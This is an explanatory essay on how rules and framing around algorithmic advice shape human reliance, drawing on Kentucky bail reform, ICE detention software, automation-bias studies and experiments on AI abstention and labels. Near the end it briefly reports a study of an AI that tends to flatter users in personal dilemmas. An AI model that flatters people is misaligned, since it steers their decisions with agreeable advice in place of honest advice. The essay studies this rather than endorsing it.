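People arrested in the United States often have to post bail money to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail because he couldn't pay the $7,500 bail a judge set in 2018.

A Kentucky judge makes this decision in a few minutes. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer phones the judge and describes the person and the alleged incident. In 2011 the officer also scored each defendant on 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer could tell the judge the level but didn't pass on the score. The state's pretrial agency had built the checklist from a regression on past cases, so it was much simpler than the AI in the hospital example.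 But like the radiologist, the judge had a prediction to consider and full responsibility for the result.

The new law recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could still require money bail from a low-risk defendant by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses the law to test two theories. One is that a recommendation matters only because it conveys a prediction. In that case, the law's recommendation should have changed nothing, because judges already had the prediction. The other is that a recommendation also shields judges from blame, which should have made them more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants. In the threshold model, a judge who fears a wrongful release four times as much as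 needlessly requiring money bail will release anyone whose risk is below 20%. If the law halves her fear of a wrongful release by reducing the blame she would face, she will release anyone below 33%, even though her opinion of the score hasn't improved.

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring formula did not change. The law was about 150 pages long and made other changes too. One required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have altered the mix of defendants reaching a judge, so Albright dropped those offences from the data.

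### How much the judges changed

Before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 31% of them. Albright calls this outcome lenient bail. She compared how it changed for the cases with a new recommendation and for those without one:

effect = change in lenient bail at low and moderate risk − change in lenient bail at high risk

Subtracting the change among high-risk defendants removes the effect of anything that influenced all defendants equally, such as crowded jails. This leaves a rise of 15 percentage points, or about 50%. The estimate in the paper's regression table, which lists 142,466 cases, is 16 to 17 points. The two groups showed no sign of diverging before the law, although the data include less than three months from that period.

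Lenient bail became more common at every score from 0 to 13. It rose by 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60% among defendants with a score of 0, and by 10.1 points from a base of 18% among those with a score of 13. But judges still demanded money in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the same reform had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky, and that judges differed widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with a large effect on bail decisions, because a rule can greatly change the decisions it targets without much changing the outcome its designers wanted. Some defendants who have to post money do so and go home, so sparing them the payment doesn't reduce the number of people in jail. Kentucky judges can also revise bail for people who haven't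 paid within a day, so some of the defendants the law helped might have been released soon anyway.

Albright also compares defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Those with 13 points received a recommendation of release and those with 14 did not, although their predicted risk was almost the same. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. The judge also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the line were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. But those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so Albright subtracts the old gap and attributes the remaining 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants with 14 points, so this is an increase of about 40%.

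### Had the judges been using the risk levels?

That calculation assumes that judges heard the risk levels as often before the law as after it, but they may not have. Officers and judges could leave the levels out of the phone call until June 2011, when the law made the levels a required part of it. Some judges may therefore have been hearing "moderate" or "high" for the first time, and the label could account for some of the 6.2 points.

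No record exists of what the officers said on each call, so Albright estimated it indirectly. The law recommended release at both low and moderate risk, so crossing the line between them changes the label without changing the recommendation.

| Line between risk levels | What changes at the line | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | Label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
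| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | Label, felony record and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

If every judge heard the label after the law, the 9.9 points are its full effect at the lower line. The earlier gap of 7.9 points is what one would see if judges had used the label in only some cases:

share of cases in which judges used the levels before the law = 7.9 / 9.9 = 80%

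In the other 20%, the law introduced the label along with the recommendation. So at the upper line

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of the label

The label's effect at that line is unknown, but it is at most 8.1 points. That would be its effect if it caused all of the 6.5-point gap there before the law while reaching only 80% of cases (6.5 / 0.80). The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which Albright reports as an increase of 30–40% in lenient bail.

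This range corrects the 40% for defendants near the line, not the 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants as a whole. Albright couldn't correct the 50% in the same way because the data don't show how a judge reacts to hearing any risk level as opposed to none. An earlier version of the paper put the increase near the line at 50%, and McKay's article repeats that number.

The lower limit depends heavily on the 80%, which comes from two estimated gaps, one of them based on less than three months of cases. If judges had used the levels in 60% of cases before the law, the same arithmetic would put the lower limit at 1.9 points. At 50% it would fall just below zero, so the label alone could account for the entire difference at the line. Albright treats the 80% as exact, so the true range of uncertainty is wider than 30–40%.

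A simpler check avoids the problem. In about 7% of cases, the defendant had been arrested for a misdemeanour and had a score of 0, meaning no earlier convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges could see that these defendants were low risk without a checklist, so the label should have made little difference. Before the law, judges gave them lenient bail 66% of the time, and the law raised that by about 15 percentage points.

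### Did the law raise judges' opinion of the score?

The legislature may have raised judges' opinion of the risk score by writing it into law, just as the hospital's box might have seemed to endorse the AI. Albright's first theory doesn't cover this possibility because it assumes that a recommendation tells judges only the defendant's risk level. In an experiment, researchers would worry about information equivalence here and could ask the judges what they believed. Nobody asked the Kentucky judges, but their decisions offer some clues.

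If the judges had come to trust the score more, they should have paid more attention to its labels, and the gap between low- and moderate-risk defendants should have grown. It grew by 2.0 points, but the increase isn't statistically significant. Albright attributes it to judges who were hearing the labels for the first time, but judges who had always heard them and now took them more seriously would produce the same increase.

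The correction works for both explanations. Suppose all the judges had used the levels before the law, and greater faith in the score then made each label about 25% more influential, in line with the growth from 7.9 to 9.9. The label's effect at the upper line would then have grown by at most 25% of 6.5, or about 1.6 points. Subtracting that from 6.2 leaves 4.6 points for the recommendation, the same lower limit as before. This assumes that labels gained influence in the same proportion at both lines, which may be wrong if, for example, judges who came to respect the score started to worry about the word "high" in particular.

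If the law had made judges trust the risk score more, they should have treated high-risk defendants more harshly. Albright found that judges gave these defendants lenient bail about as often after the law as before. This makes a large general rise in the score's perceived capability seem unlikely, although the data include few high-risk cases from before the law and the rate of lenient bail was already low.

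Neither test can detect every change of belief. The labels rank defendants without giving probabilities, so a judge might not have known whether "moderate" meant a 10% or a 30% chance of missing court or being arrested again. The legislature recommended release for moderate as well as low risk, which may have led judges to think both groups were safer than they had supposed. If judges lowered both estimates, they would have released more people on both sides of the lower line, and the gap between the groups might not have changed. They would also have had no reason to change how they treated high-risk defendants.

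The misdemeanour cases are the best answer to this objection. A judge had little to learn about the risk posed by someone with no record and a minor charge, yet lenient bail rose by about as much for these defendants as for the rest. Some judges may have demanded money from the misdemeanour defendants out of habit, or because they thought the charge called for it, and a better opinion of the checklist wouldn't have changed either motive. Kentucky is therefore good evidence that a recommendation with a mild duty to explain can change professional decisions directly. It doesn't show that the indirect effect was zero in the other 93% of cases.

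### Was it fear of blame?

Albright thinks the recommendation gave judges someone else to blame. She told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". During New York's bail reforms, some judges routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Albright also cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime. The later defendants are no more dangerous, but a judge who releases one of them may expect more scrutiny. The judge may also overestimate the danger for a while, so the finding could reflect beliefs about risk rather than fear of blame.

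The Kentucky data contain no measure of blame, and the rule could also have affected judges directly in other ways. Judges may have felt a duty to respect the legislature's recommendation, like the participants who waited in the traffic-light experiment. Or having to give a reason may have changed their decisions. Saying "flight risk" takes a second, so the effort can't matter much, but a judge who has to explain why she is about to demand money from a first-time shoplifter might realise that she has no reason. In that case the rule would have improved her thinking and not just discouraged her from disagreeing.

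The recommendation and the duty to give a reason began on the same day and applied to the same defendants, so no comparison in the data can separate their effects. A state could separate them by introducing the recommendation everywhere and the duty to explain in a randomly chosen half of its counties. To test for fear of blame, it could also compare judges who face an election soon with judges who have just won one.

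### When the predictions change as well

In June 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the software that advises its officers on whether to detain people. Until then the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after the change. The share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention almost indiscriminately, but officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

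The effect is similar in size to the one in Kentucky, but the study can't show why it occurred. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time as its recommendations, and Hausman says he cannot measure the relative importance of the two changes. Officers may have detained more people to avoid trouble with a supervisor, or because they believed the new scores. In Kentucky the formula stayed fixed, so Albright could draw conclusions about the recommendation alone.

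Still, one detail of the ICE system helps to identify what deters an override. Before the change, officers rejected well over half of recommendations to release and almost no recommendations to detain. *The Human Factor*, a study of how ICE officers and supervisors disagreed with the tool, reports that officers had to enter an explanation on screen whenever they rejected a recommendation. If the explanation was equally tedious for both kinds of rejection, typing it can't account for the difference. Something else must have made officers much less willing to release people against advice than to detain them against it, and Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence from their superiors may be part of it. In the hospital of the running example, too, a required explanation may have no effect in one situation and be decisive in another, depending on who reads it.

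The lopsidedness isn't inherent to recommendations to detain. In one criminal court setting that Hausman cites, judges rejected over half of the recommendations to detain and only 12% of those to release. *The Human Factor* adds that dissent from the ICE tool varied with the electoral cycle within the same version of the algorithm. Officers' views of its accuracy presumably didn't follow that cycle, so this too looks like a response to political pressure.

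### Whether the lost overrides were any good

Whether a compliance rule does harm depends on the quality of the overrides it prevents. This is unusually hard to judge in bail cases because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a way to measure override quality despite these missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges in their setting did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most of the overrides by the judges who did worse were no better than random.

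A rule that discouraged overrides would probably have improved the majority's decisions, whatever its effect on their beliefs, but it would have wasted the minority's knowledge, which the algorithm lacked. A flat penalty treats both groups alike, and may even fall harder on the better judges if they are more conscientious about giving honest reasons.

Requiring people to give reasons could in principle work better than a flat penalty, by stopping only the overrides they can't defend. Hausman describes an example from policing. When New York's police department began requiring more documentation for street stops, officers made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband. The paperwork apparently discouraged stops based on weaker hunches more than those based on stronger ones. Judges whose overrides are no better than random may not benefit in the same way, because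 people can drop their weakest objections only if they know which ones they are. The officers had some idea of when a stop was likely to be fruitful, but it isn't clear that most of the judges had a similar sense of when the algorithm was wrong.

### Holding people to account for accuracy

The rules in Kentucky and at ICE required people to explain any disagreement with the advice. An organisation can also hold people accountable for whether they are right, whatever the advice was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that appear to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. Most experiments on accountability and automation bias come from simulated flying, where psychologists began studying the bias in the 1990s.

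*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the standard task. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated trips on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when an event needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce an event on six occasions, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

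Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events overall, compared with 84% for students without it. But when the aid failed to announce six events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of them, while students without it missed 0.2. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one person obeyed none.

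No rule in this experiment favoured the aid. Afterwards, the students estimated on average that its instructions had been right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. If those estimates reflect what they believed during the task, overrating the aid's accuracy is unlikely to explain their errors. They had reliable instruments in front of them, but the joystick task demanded constant attention, and many may not have looked at the instruments. If so, dropping a compliance rule or publishing the aid's error rate would do little good, and it would be more useful to find ways to get people to check the instruments.

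In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different aspects of their performance on a simulated flight with an automated aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. They learned nothing new about the aid from being held accountable, so the most likely explanation is that they checked its output more carefully.

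Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights with similar opportunities for both kinds of error, and varied whether the pilots were externally accountable. External accountability had no significant effect. When the researchers then looked at the pilots' own reports, those who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

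That second finding is much weaker evidence than the experiment with students, because the researchers didn't assign the feeling of accountability. Careful pilots may both feel responsible and check their instruments. A plausible reason the manipulation had no effect is that airline pilots are already accountable for a great deal, so an experimenter's request adds little, whereas students taking part for course credit start with almost no accountability. If so, a hospital shouldn't expect a new accountability rule to affect radiologists, who already sign their reports, as much as the manipulation affected students.

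Professional tennis provides a field example in which the stakes did change. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, lets players challenge a call and have it overturned in front of the crowd. In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues compared umpires' calls before and after tournaments introduced it. The umpires made fewer mistakes overall. They also became more likely to call a ball in, so they wrongly called balls out less often and wrongly called them in more often. Albright cites the study as a case in which the possibility of being publicly corrected by an AI makes a mistake worse for the person who makes it.

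The umpires weren't relying on the AI in the sense used here, since they had to make each call before seeing Hawk-Eye's result. The case is useful because no change in their opinion of Hawk-Eye could have led them to copy it. Hawk-Eye instead changed the penalty for being wrong, by different amounts for the two errors. Wrongly calling a ball out stops a rally that should have continued, which is presumably the more embarrassing mistake to have replayed on a screen. The umpires paid more attention and also moved their threshold, but a count of "in" calls alone would have shown only the change in threshold.

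### Why some rules produce deference and others produce checking

A small extension of the threshold model shows why rules that all sound like accountability can have opposite effects. Suppose the AI has advised on a scan and the radiologist can either accept its reading at once or first take a close look, which always reveals the truth. Checking can help her only if the AI is wrong, and then only if she goes on to override it. So

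gain from checking = chance the AI is wrong × (cost of an error − cost of overriding)

She looks closely at a scan if this gain exceeds the effort of doing so. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20% of scans, and she counts an error as a loss of 1 and a close look as a loss of 0.10. The table shows what she does under different rules if she counts writing a reason as a loss of 0.6 and the hospital's penalty for an error, whoever made it first, is 0.5.

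| Rule | Gain from checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | Yes |
| Written reason for rejecting the AI's reading | 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08 | No |
| Written reason for every reading | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | Yes |
| Penalty for any error | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 | Yes |
| Written reason for rejecting, and penalty for any error | 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.6) = 0.18 | Yes |

Her opinion of the AI is the same in every row. When she has to write a reason only for disagreeing, looking closely can leave her with an unpleasant choice between typing a reason and signing something she knows is wrong, so it becomes easier not to look. When she has to write a reason either way, she has to type whether or not she looks closely, so the typing no longer discourages her from looking. A penalty for errors gives her more reason to look, and a large enough penalty outweighs the deterrent effect of having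 to justify disagreement.

These gains depend on how often she thinks the AI is wrong. If she believed it erred on only 5% of scans, the gain with no rule would be 0.05 and she wouldn't check. Perceived capability and a one-sided rule can therefore have the same effect on both effort and final choices. Researchers who record how long people look at a case still need a separate measure of belief to tell which is responsible.

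Checking is also more effective in the model than it often is in practice. Almog's observed freelancers took extra time, but it didn't make them more accurate. The students in the flight simulator had gauges that were always right, so anyone who looked could catch the aid's mistakes, but a radiologist who looks again at a faint shadow may learn nothing more. And a person who must write a reason for every reading can write "agree with AI" without opening the scan, in which case the rule takes time without any benefit.

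People also care about who will read their reasons. If a radiologist knows that her supervisor admires the AI, agreeing with it is the safest way to prepare for the supervisor's questions, even if the rule formally treats agreeing and disagreeing alike. Almog's freelancers were under the opposite pressure, to reject the AI's advice. A rule is most likely to encourage people to check the advice if the reviewer judges whether their answer is correct and has no stake in whether it matched the AI's.

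Holding people accountable for accuracy requires someone to find out the truth. In tennis, the correct call appears on a screen within seconds, whichever kind of mistake the umpire has made. McKay points out that in a bail court, only mistaken releases come to light. A Kentucky judge held accountable for her visible errors would therefore have had reason to jail more people, but not necessarily to think harder about each of them. The hospital has a milder version of this problem, because biopsies soon expose false alarms while a missed cancer may take years to appear. To hold radiologists accountable for accuracy, it could mix archived scans with known diagnoses into their work and score their readings of those scans.

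## What happens when the rule binds the AI instead of the person?

The hospital could also leave its radiologists free to disagree and make a rule for the AI instead. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of every 100 scans, but only half the time on the 20 hardest. If the hospital sets it to give no reading on those 20, it is right on 70 of the remaining 80, or 87.5%. Radiologists face no penalty for overriding the AI, but those who know about the rule have good reason to follow the remaining advice more often.

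Suppose a radiologist's own reading of a scan suggests a 15% chance of cancer, and her threshold for ordering a follow-up is 50%. If she believes the AI is right 80% of the time, its mark raises her estimate to 41% and she clears the patient. If she believes it is right 87.5% of the time, its mark raises her estimate to 55% and she orders the follow-up. But she would also order it if the hospital had announced the rule and the AI were actually withholding readings at random, which would leave the remaining advice no better than before. Announcing a rule can therefore increase reliance on the advice by more than the advice has improved.

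### What people may conclude from a refusal

A radiologist who sees the AI decline to read a scan may decide that it isn't up to the job, and so think less of all its readings. Or she may decide that it is cautious and answers only when it is fairly sure, and so think better of the readings it does give. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, suggest that an occasional refusal may look prudent while repeated refusals look like incompetence.

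She may also take a refusal as a sign of honesty, which could make her more willing to depend on the AI even if her estimate of its accuracy stays the same. Some people seem to read disclaimers this way. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested warnings that AI-generated information might be wrong or incomplete. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and that this increased their confidence in the information. Comments like this show that the reaction exists but not how common it is.

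If the hospital publishes the rule, radiologists may assume that someone has vetted the advice that remains. Misinformation researchers call a similar problem the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some content make people think unmarked content is more accurate than it is. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacies in online text, and one user raised the same concern about passages the tool did not highlight.

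People can draw the wrong conclusion when an AI gives no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld predictions likely to harm their decisions. Withholding partly offset the damage that inaccurate predictions did to treatment accuracy. But clinicians who knew that the AI was withholding a prediction made significantly more false negative errors, in which a person misses something that is there. Perhaps some took the lack of a prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, which would make their mistakes omission errors.

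The wording of the message can change this behaviour. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used real conservation data and varied what people learned when the AI left a case to them. People's judgements were considerably more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred to them but couldn't see its prediction.

### An AI that stays silent at random

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) separated people's response to silence from their response to better advice by making the AI stay silent at random. Its advice was always sound, whether or not it ever stayed silent.

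The researchers recruited 600 Americans online to make eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

One group received AI advice on every decision, while for the other group the AI gave none on two decisions, chosen at random from the third through the sixth, and displayed only "No advice available". The second group read in its instructions that the AI offered recommendations only when they would be highly valuable, and that its advice was "high-confidence, high-value input". This was false, since the AI withheld advice at random, but it resembles what a company might tell its users.

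On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't picked. The main outcome was how often people switched to it, so this experiment measured reliance as behaviour. Its acceptance rate is the switch rate defined earlier.

The researchers analysed 455 participants after excluding people who failed checks of their attention or their understanding of the instructions. They classed the 115 who rated their own financial skills highest as perceived experts.

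| Share who switched to the AI's advice | AI always advised | AI sometimes stayed silent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High perceived expertise (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The overall switch rate was about 64% with either AI, so a company looking only at the average would have concluded that silence made no difference. The gap between the two rows is statistically significant, but the fall among people with lower perceived expertise could be due to chance. When the researchers broadened the definition of an expert to include 174 or 219 people, the gap between experts and others shrank and was no longer significant.

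These experts were members of the public who rated their own skills highly. Their actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded to the silences, and a hospital can't assume that radiologists would respond the same way.

The selective AI's silences seem to have prevented a decline in switching more than they caused a rise. Among perceived experts whose first answer was wrong, those with the constantly advising AI switched 57% of the time in early decisions and 41% in later ones. Those with the selective AI switched 61% of the time before its first silence and 67% afterwards. The decline in the constantly advised group is uncertain (p = 0.08) because few perceived experts gave wrong first answers.

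Withholding advice also led to worse answers. From the third to the sixth decision, 91% of final answers were good in the group that always had advice, compared with 83% in the group that sometimes went without. This system withheld sound advice, whereas a real one would be meant to withhold bad advice.

The two groups also differed in how often the AI disagreed with them. In cases where the selective AI stayed silent, the other AI recommended the good option that the participant hadn't chosen, even if their own choice was just as good. Over the first six decisions, the constantly advised group met about three disagreements each and the other group about one. The perceived experts may have tired of being contradicted. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people who met more disagreements switched less later, but they could check this in only 55 people.

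### How much did the lighter burden explain?

Wolczynski and colleagues proposed that when the AI is silent, confident people get a rest from weighing its judgement against their own. After the last decision, participants rated how mentally demanding the AI was to understand, how hard it was to tell when to rely on it, and how much effort it took to find the important information in its advice. On a five-point scale, the perceived experts' average burden was 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 with the selective AI. Everyone else averaged 2.81 in both groups.

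In the mediation analysis of all 455 participants, the lighter burden raised perceived experts' switch rate by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (indirect effect through burden +0.023, 95% interval 0.003 to 0.062). For everyone else, the estimated effect was about zero (−0.001).

Wolczynski and colleagues write that burden accounts for the different responses of the two groups, but the 2.3 points they attribute to burden are only about 15% of the 15.1-point rise among perceived experts, which leaves most of the rise unexplained. Their model's estimate of the direct effect is almost exactly zero, but this doesn't show that burden explains the rest, because the model assumes that the direct effect is the same for both groups. Silence raised switching among perceived experts, the smaller group, and lowered it among everyone else. These effects roughly cancelled out, so any single estimate for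 both groups had to be near zero.

Even the 2.3 points depend on the assumption that people with different burden ratings were otherwise alike. People also gave these ratings after making the choices the ratings are supposed to explain, so rejecting the AI's advice may have made them remember it as hard to use. Wolczynski and colleagues acknowledge the timing problem and say only that the result is consistent with their explanation.

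The hospital's box pushes radiologists towards the AI's reading, but the effort of considering the advice pushes them away from it. Taking the advice seriously is a chore, and the easiest way to avoid it is to ignore the AI. A questionnaire that asked radiologists only how demanding they found the system would not distinguish between these two burdens.

### Neither obligation nor perceived capability

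The mediator in this analysis was neither a sense of obligation nor perceived capability. Nobody had to follow the AI or justify rejecting it, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a compliance rule.

The researchers separately measured something close to perceived capability by asking participants how confident they were in each recommendation, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the last two decisions, perceived experts averaged 76 with the selective AI and 78 with the AI that always advised. So there is no sign that they thought the selective AI's advice was better, even though the instructions had called it "high-confidence".

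That check is too imprecise to rule the explanation out. The selective AI could have raised perceived experts' confidence by about 4 points, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. Given how closely confidence went with switching, a rise that large would predict roughly three-quarters as much extra switching as the lighter burden did. Confidence in one recommendation also differs from a belief about how often the AI is right.

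The researchers also doubt that the favourable instructions alone explain the result, because the two groups of perceived experts switched at similar rates before the first silence. But this comparison included so few cases that it could have missed a large effect.

The experiment can't reveal commission errors because the advice was always appropriate. On the last two decisions, 87% of the perceived experts' final answers were good with the selective AI, compared with 78% with the AI that always advised. But when every recommendation is good, switching more often can only help. If the AI had been wrong one time in five, the same willingness to switch might have led people to abandon good answers for bad ones. RSR, the share of wrong advice that people reject when their initial answer was right, can't be calculated because the AI gave no wrong advice.

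Wolczynski and colleagues compared cases where the advice would improve a person's answer with cases where it offered an equally good alternative. Silence appeared to increase switching among perceived experts more when the advice would improve their answer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that perceived experts could spot bad advice.

### When the AI declines to answer

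Nahar and colleagues tested whether people think better of an AI's answers if it sometimes refuses to answer. They showed 599 Americans 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with responses that language models had written in advance. Some answers were true and others were hallucinations, which are plausible but false.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups. In one, the AI never refused to answer. In the other four, it refused either 2 or 4 of the 18 questions, either without explanation or saying that it had found too little relevant information or conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response, the accuracy of each answer, and how confident the AI seemed. At the end, they evaluated the AI as a whole.

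People were most satisfied with true answers, then hallucinations, then refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the true answers. When refusals were rare, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When refusals were more frequent, an explanation raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

But the refusals didn't detectably affect how accurate people thought the other answers were, or how confident the AI seemed when it gave them. Overall evaluations of the AI didn't differ detectably between the five groups either, except among people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the AIs that sometimes did.

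These results count against the idea that when an AI refuses to answer some questions, people automatically treat its other answers as vetted. Doing so would have been a mistake in this experiment, because the refusals contained no information about the quality of the other answers. Each pair of refusals replaced one true answer and one hallucination, so exactly half the remaining answers were false in every group.

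The experiment was also a weak test of what happens when a company announces a rule. Nobody told participants when or why the AI would refuse, except in the short explanations some of them saw. The refusals came at random points, so in the groups with two refusals, people on average rated a third of the answers before the first refusal. Those ratings couldn't reflect the refusals and would have diluted any effect. Participants also rated individual answers, and someone who knows a little law may judge a legal answer on its content, whatever she thinks of the AI.

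The experiment measured only attitudes. Participants made no decisions with the AI's help, so they had no chance to rely on it. The researchers did ask whether participants intended to use the system in future, but they averaged the answer with 12 other items into the overall evaluation and did not check whether participants later used the system.

### Calling an AI "trustworthy"

An organisation may describe the standards an AI has to meet without saying when it will refuse. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested whether it matters if guidelines describe "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". They gave 478 people one version or the other, then asked them to judge three scenarios about AI that assists drivers and to fill in a questionnaire.

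The label had no detectable effect on how competent people thought automotive AI was, whether they intended to use it, their total score for acceptance of the technology, or how much they blamed the AI in the scenarios. But people who had read about trustworthy AI agreed more strongly that automotive AI cares about our well-being and that learning to use it would be easy.

The result for well-being fits the distinction between trust and perceived capability, since people can come to think an AI is kinder without thinking it makes fewer mistakes. But the guidelines stated that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so participants may just have repeated what they had read. The result for ease of use barely reached significance (p = 0.048), and with eight questionnaire items, one such result could easily arise by chance.

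Nobody in the experiment drove a car or received advice from an AI, so this too is evidence about attitudes only. The experiment also had no group without a label, so it would have found no difference if both labels made AI seem more competent to the same degree.

People's attitudes toward an AI can change without much change in its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma from their own lives with an AI that tended to flatter them. A label warning about the flattery and its effects slightly lowered their ratings of the AI's response quality, but had little effect on how susceptible they were to its advice.

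### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied the stated rule while keeping the advice the same and measuring both behaviour and beliefs about accuracy. Wolczynski and colleagues came closest, but they changed the instructions and the silences at the same time.

The hospital group could fill this gap with archived scans. Researchers would run the same AI under two real rules, one that withholds a reading when the AI's estimated accuracy is low and one that withholds readings at random. They would keep only the scans on which both rules gave the same result. Every radiologist would then see the same scans, with the same readings shown or withheld, and the researchers would choose at random which rule to describe to her. Either description would be true, though the researchers should mention that they had selected the scans, because the AI's accuracy on them may not be typical.

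Each radiologist would read the scans alone before hearing about either rule. After hearing the description, she would make two paid forecasts of how often the AI's readings will be right and how often it would have been right on the scans it leaves out. She would then see the scans again with the AI's readings and make her final decisions. The set should include enough scans that the AI misreads to show whether a stated rule makes people accept bad advice as well as good.

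The table shows what to expect from radiologists who hear that the AI stays silent when it is unsure, compared with those who hear that it stays silent at random.

| What they conclude from the rule | Forecast for the readings it gives | Following of those readings | Scans without a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining readings have been vetted | Higher | More | May look harder |
| The AI isn't up to the job | Lower | Less | Little change |
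| The AI is honest about its limits | Little change | More | Little change |
| Silence means nothing is wrong | Little change | Little change | More missed nodules |

Everyone would get the same number of readings, so relief from having to consider them couldn't explain a difference between the groups. If people followed the advice more and the forecasts also rose, perceived capability would be a plausible explanation, though the researchers would still need the assumptions of a mediation analysis to say how much of the increase in following it caused. If people followed the advice more but the forecasts didn't rise, the researchers would have to look at trust.

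The experiment would need more participants than the 600 Wolczynski and colleagues recruited. Suppose each radiologist disagrees with the AI on 20 scans, her decisions on those scans have a correlation of 0.2, and she follows the AI about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in how often radiologists follow the AI, the experiment would need about 380 of them in each group. If the AI is wrong on only 4 of the 20 scans, it would need about 630 in each group to detect a difference of the same size in how often they accept its wrong readings.

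## Does perceived capability carry the effect of AI design on reliance?

Researchers have tested perceived capability as a mediator mostly by changing the AI's design and leaving the rules around it alone. They add explanations, adjust the AI's tone or display its reasoning, then ask people what they think of the AI and record whether they follow its advice. Participants can ignore the advice without a penalty, so a compliance rule doesn't explain any increase in reliance. Several of these experiments found that design changes people's opinion of an AI and that people with a higher opinion rely on it more, but it is much less clear that the opinion causes the reliance.

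### Ratings, questionnaires and forecasts

In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people solved 30 problems with an AI's help and rated after each one, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted it to help them. The participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing synthetic patients. The ratings predicted whether people accepted the AI's answer on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

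But a rating like this can't show whether a doctor thinks too highly of the AI. The doctors' AI was right about 71% of the time. A doctor who gives it 7 out of 10 might expect it to be right in 70% of cases, or in 90%, or might mean she finds it fairly useful.

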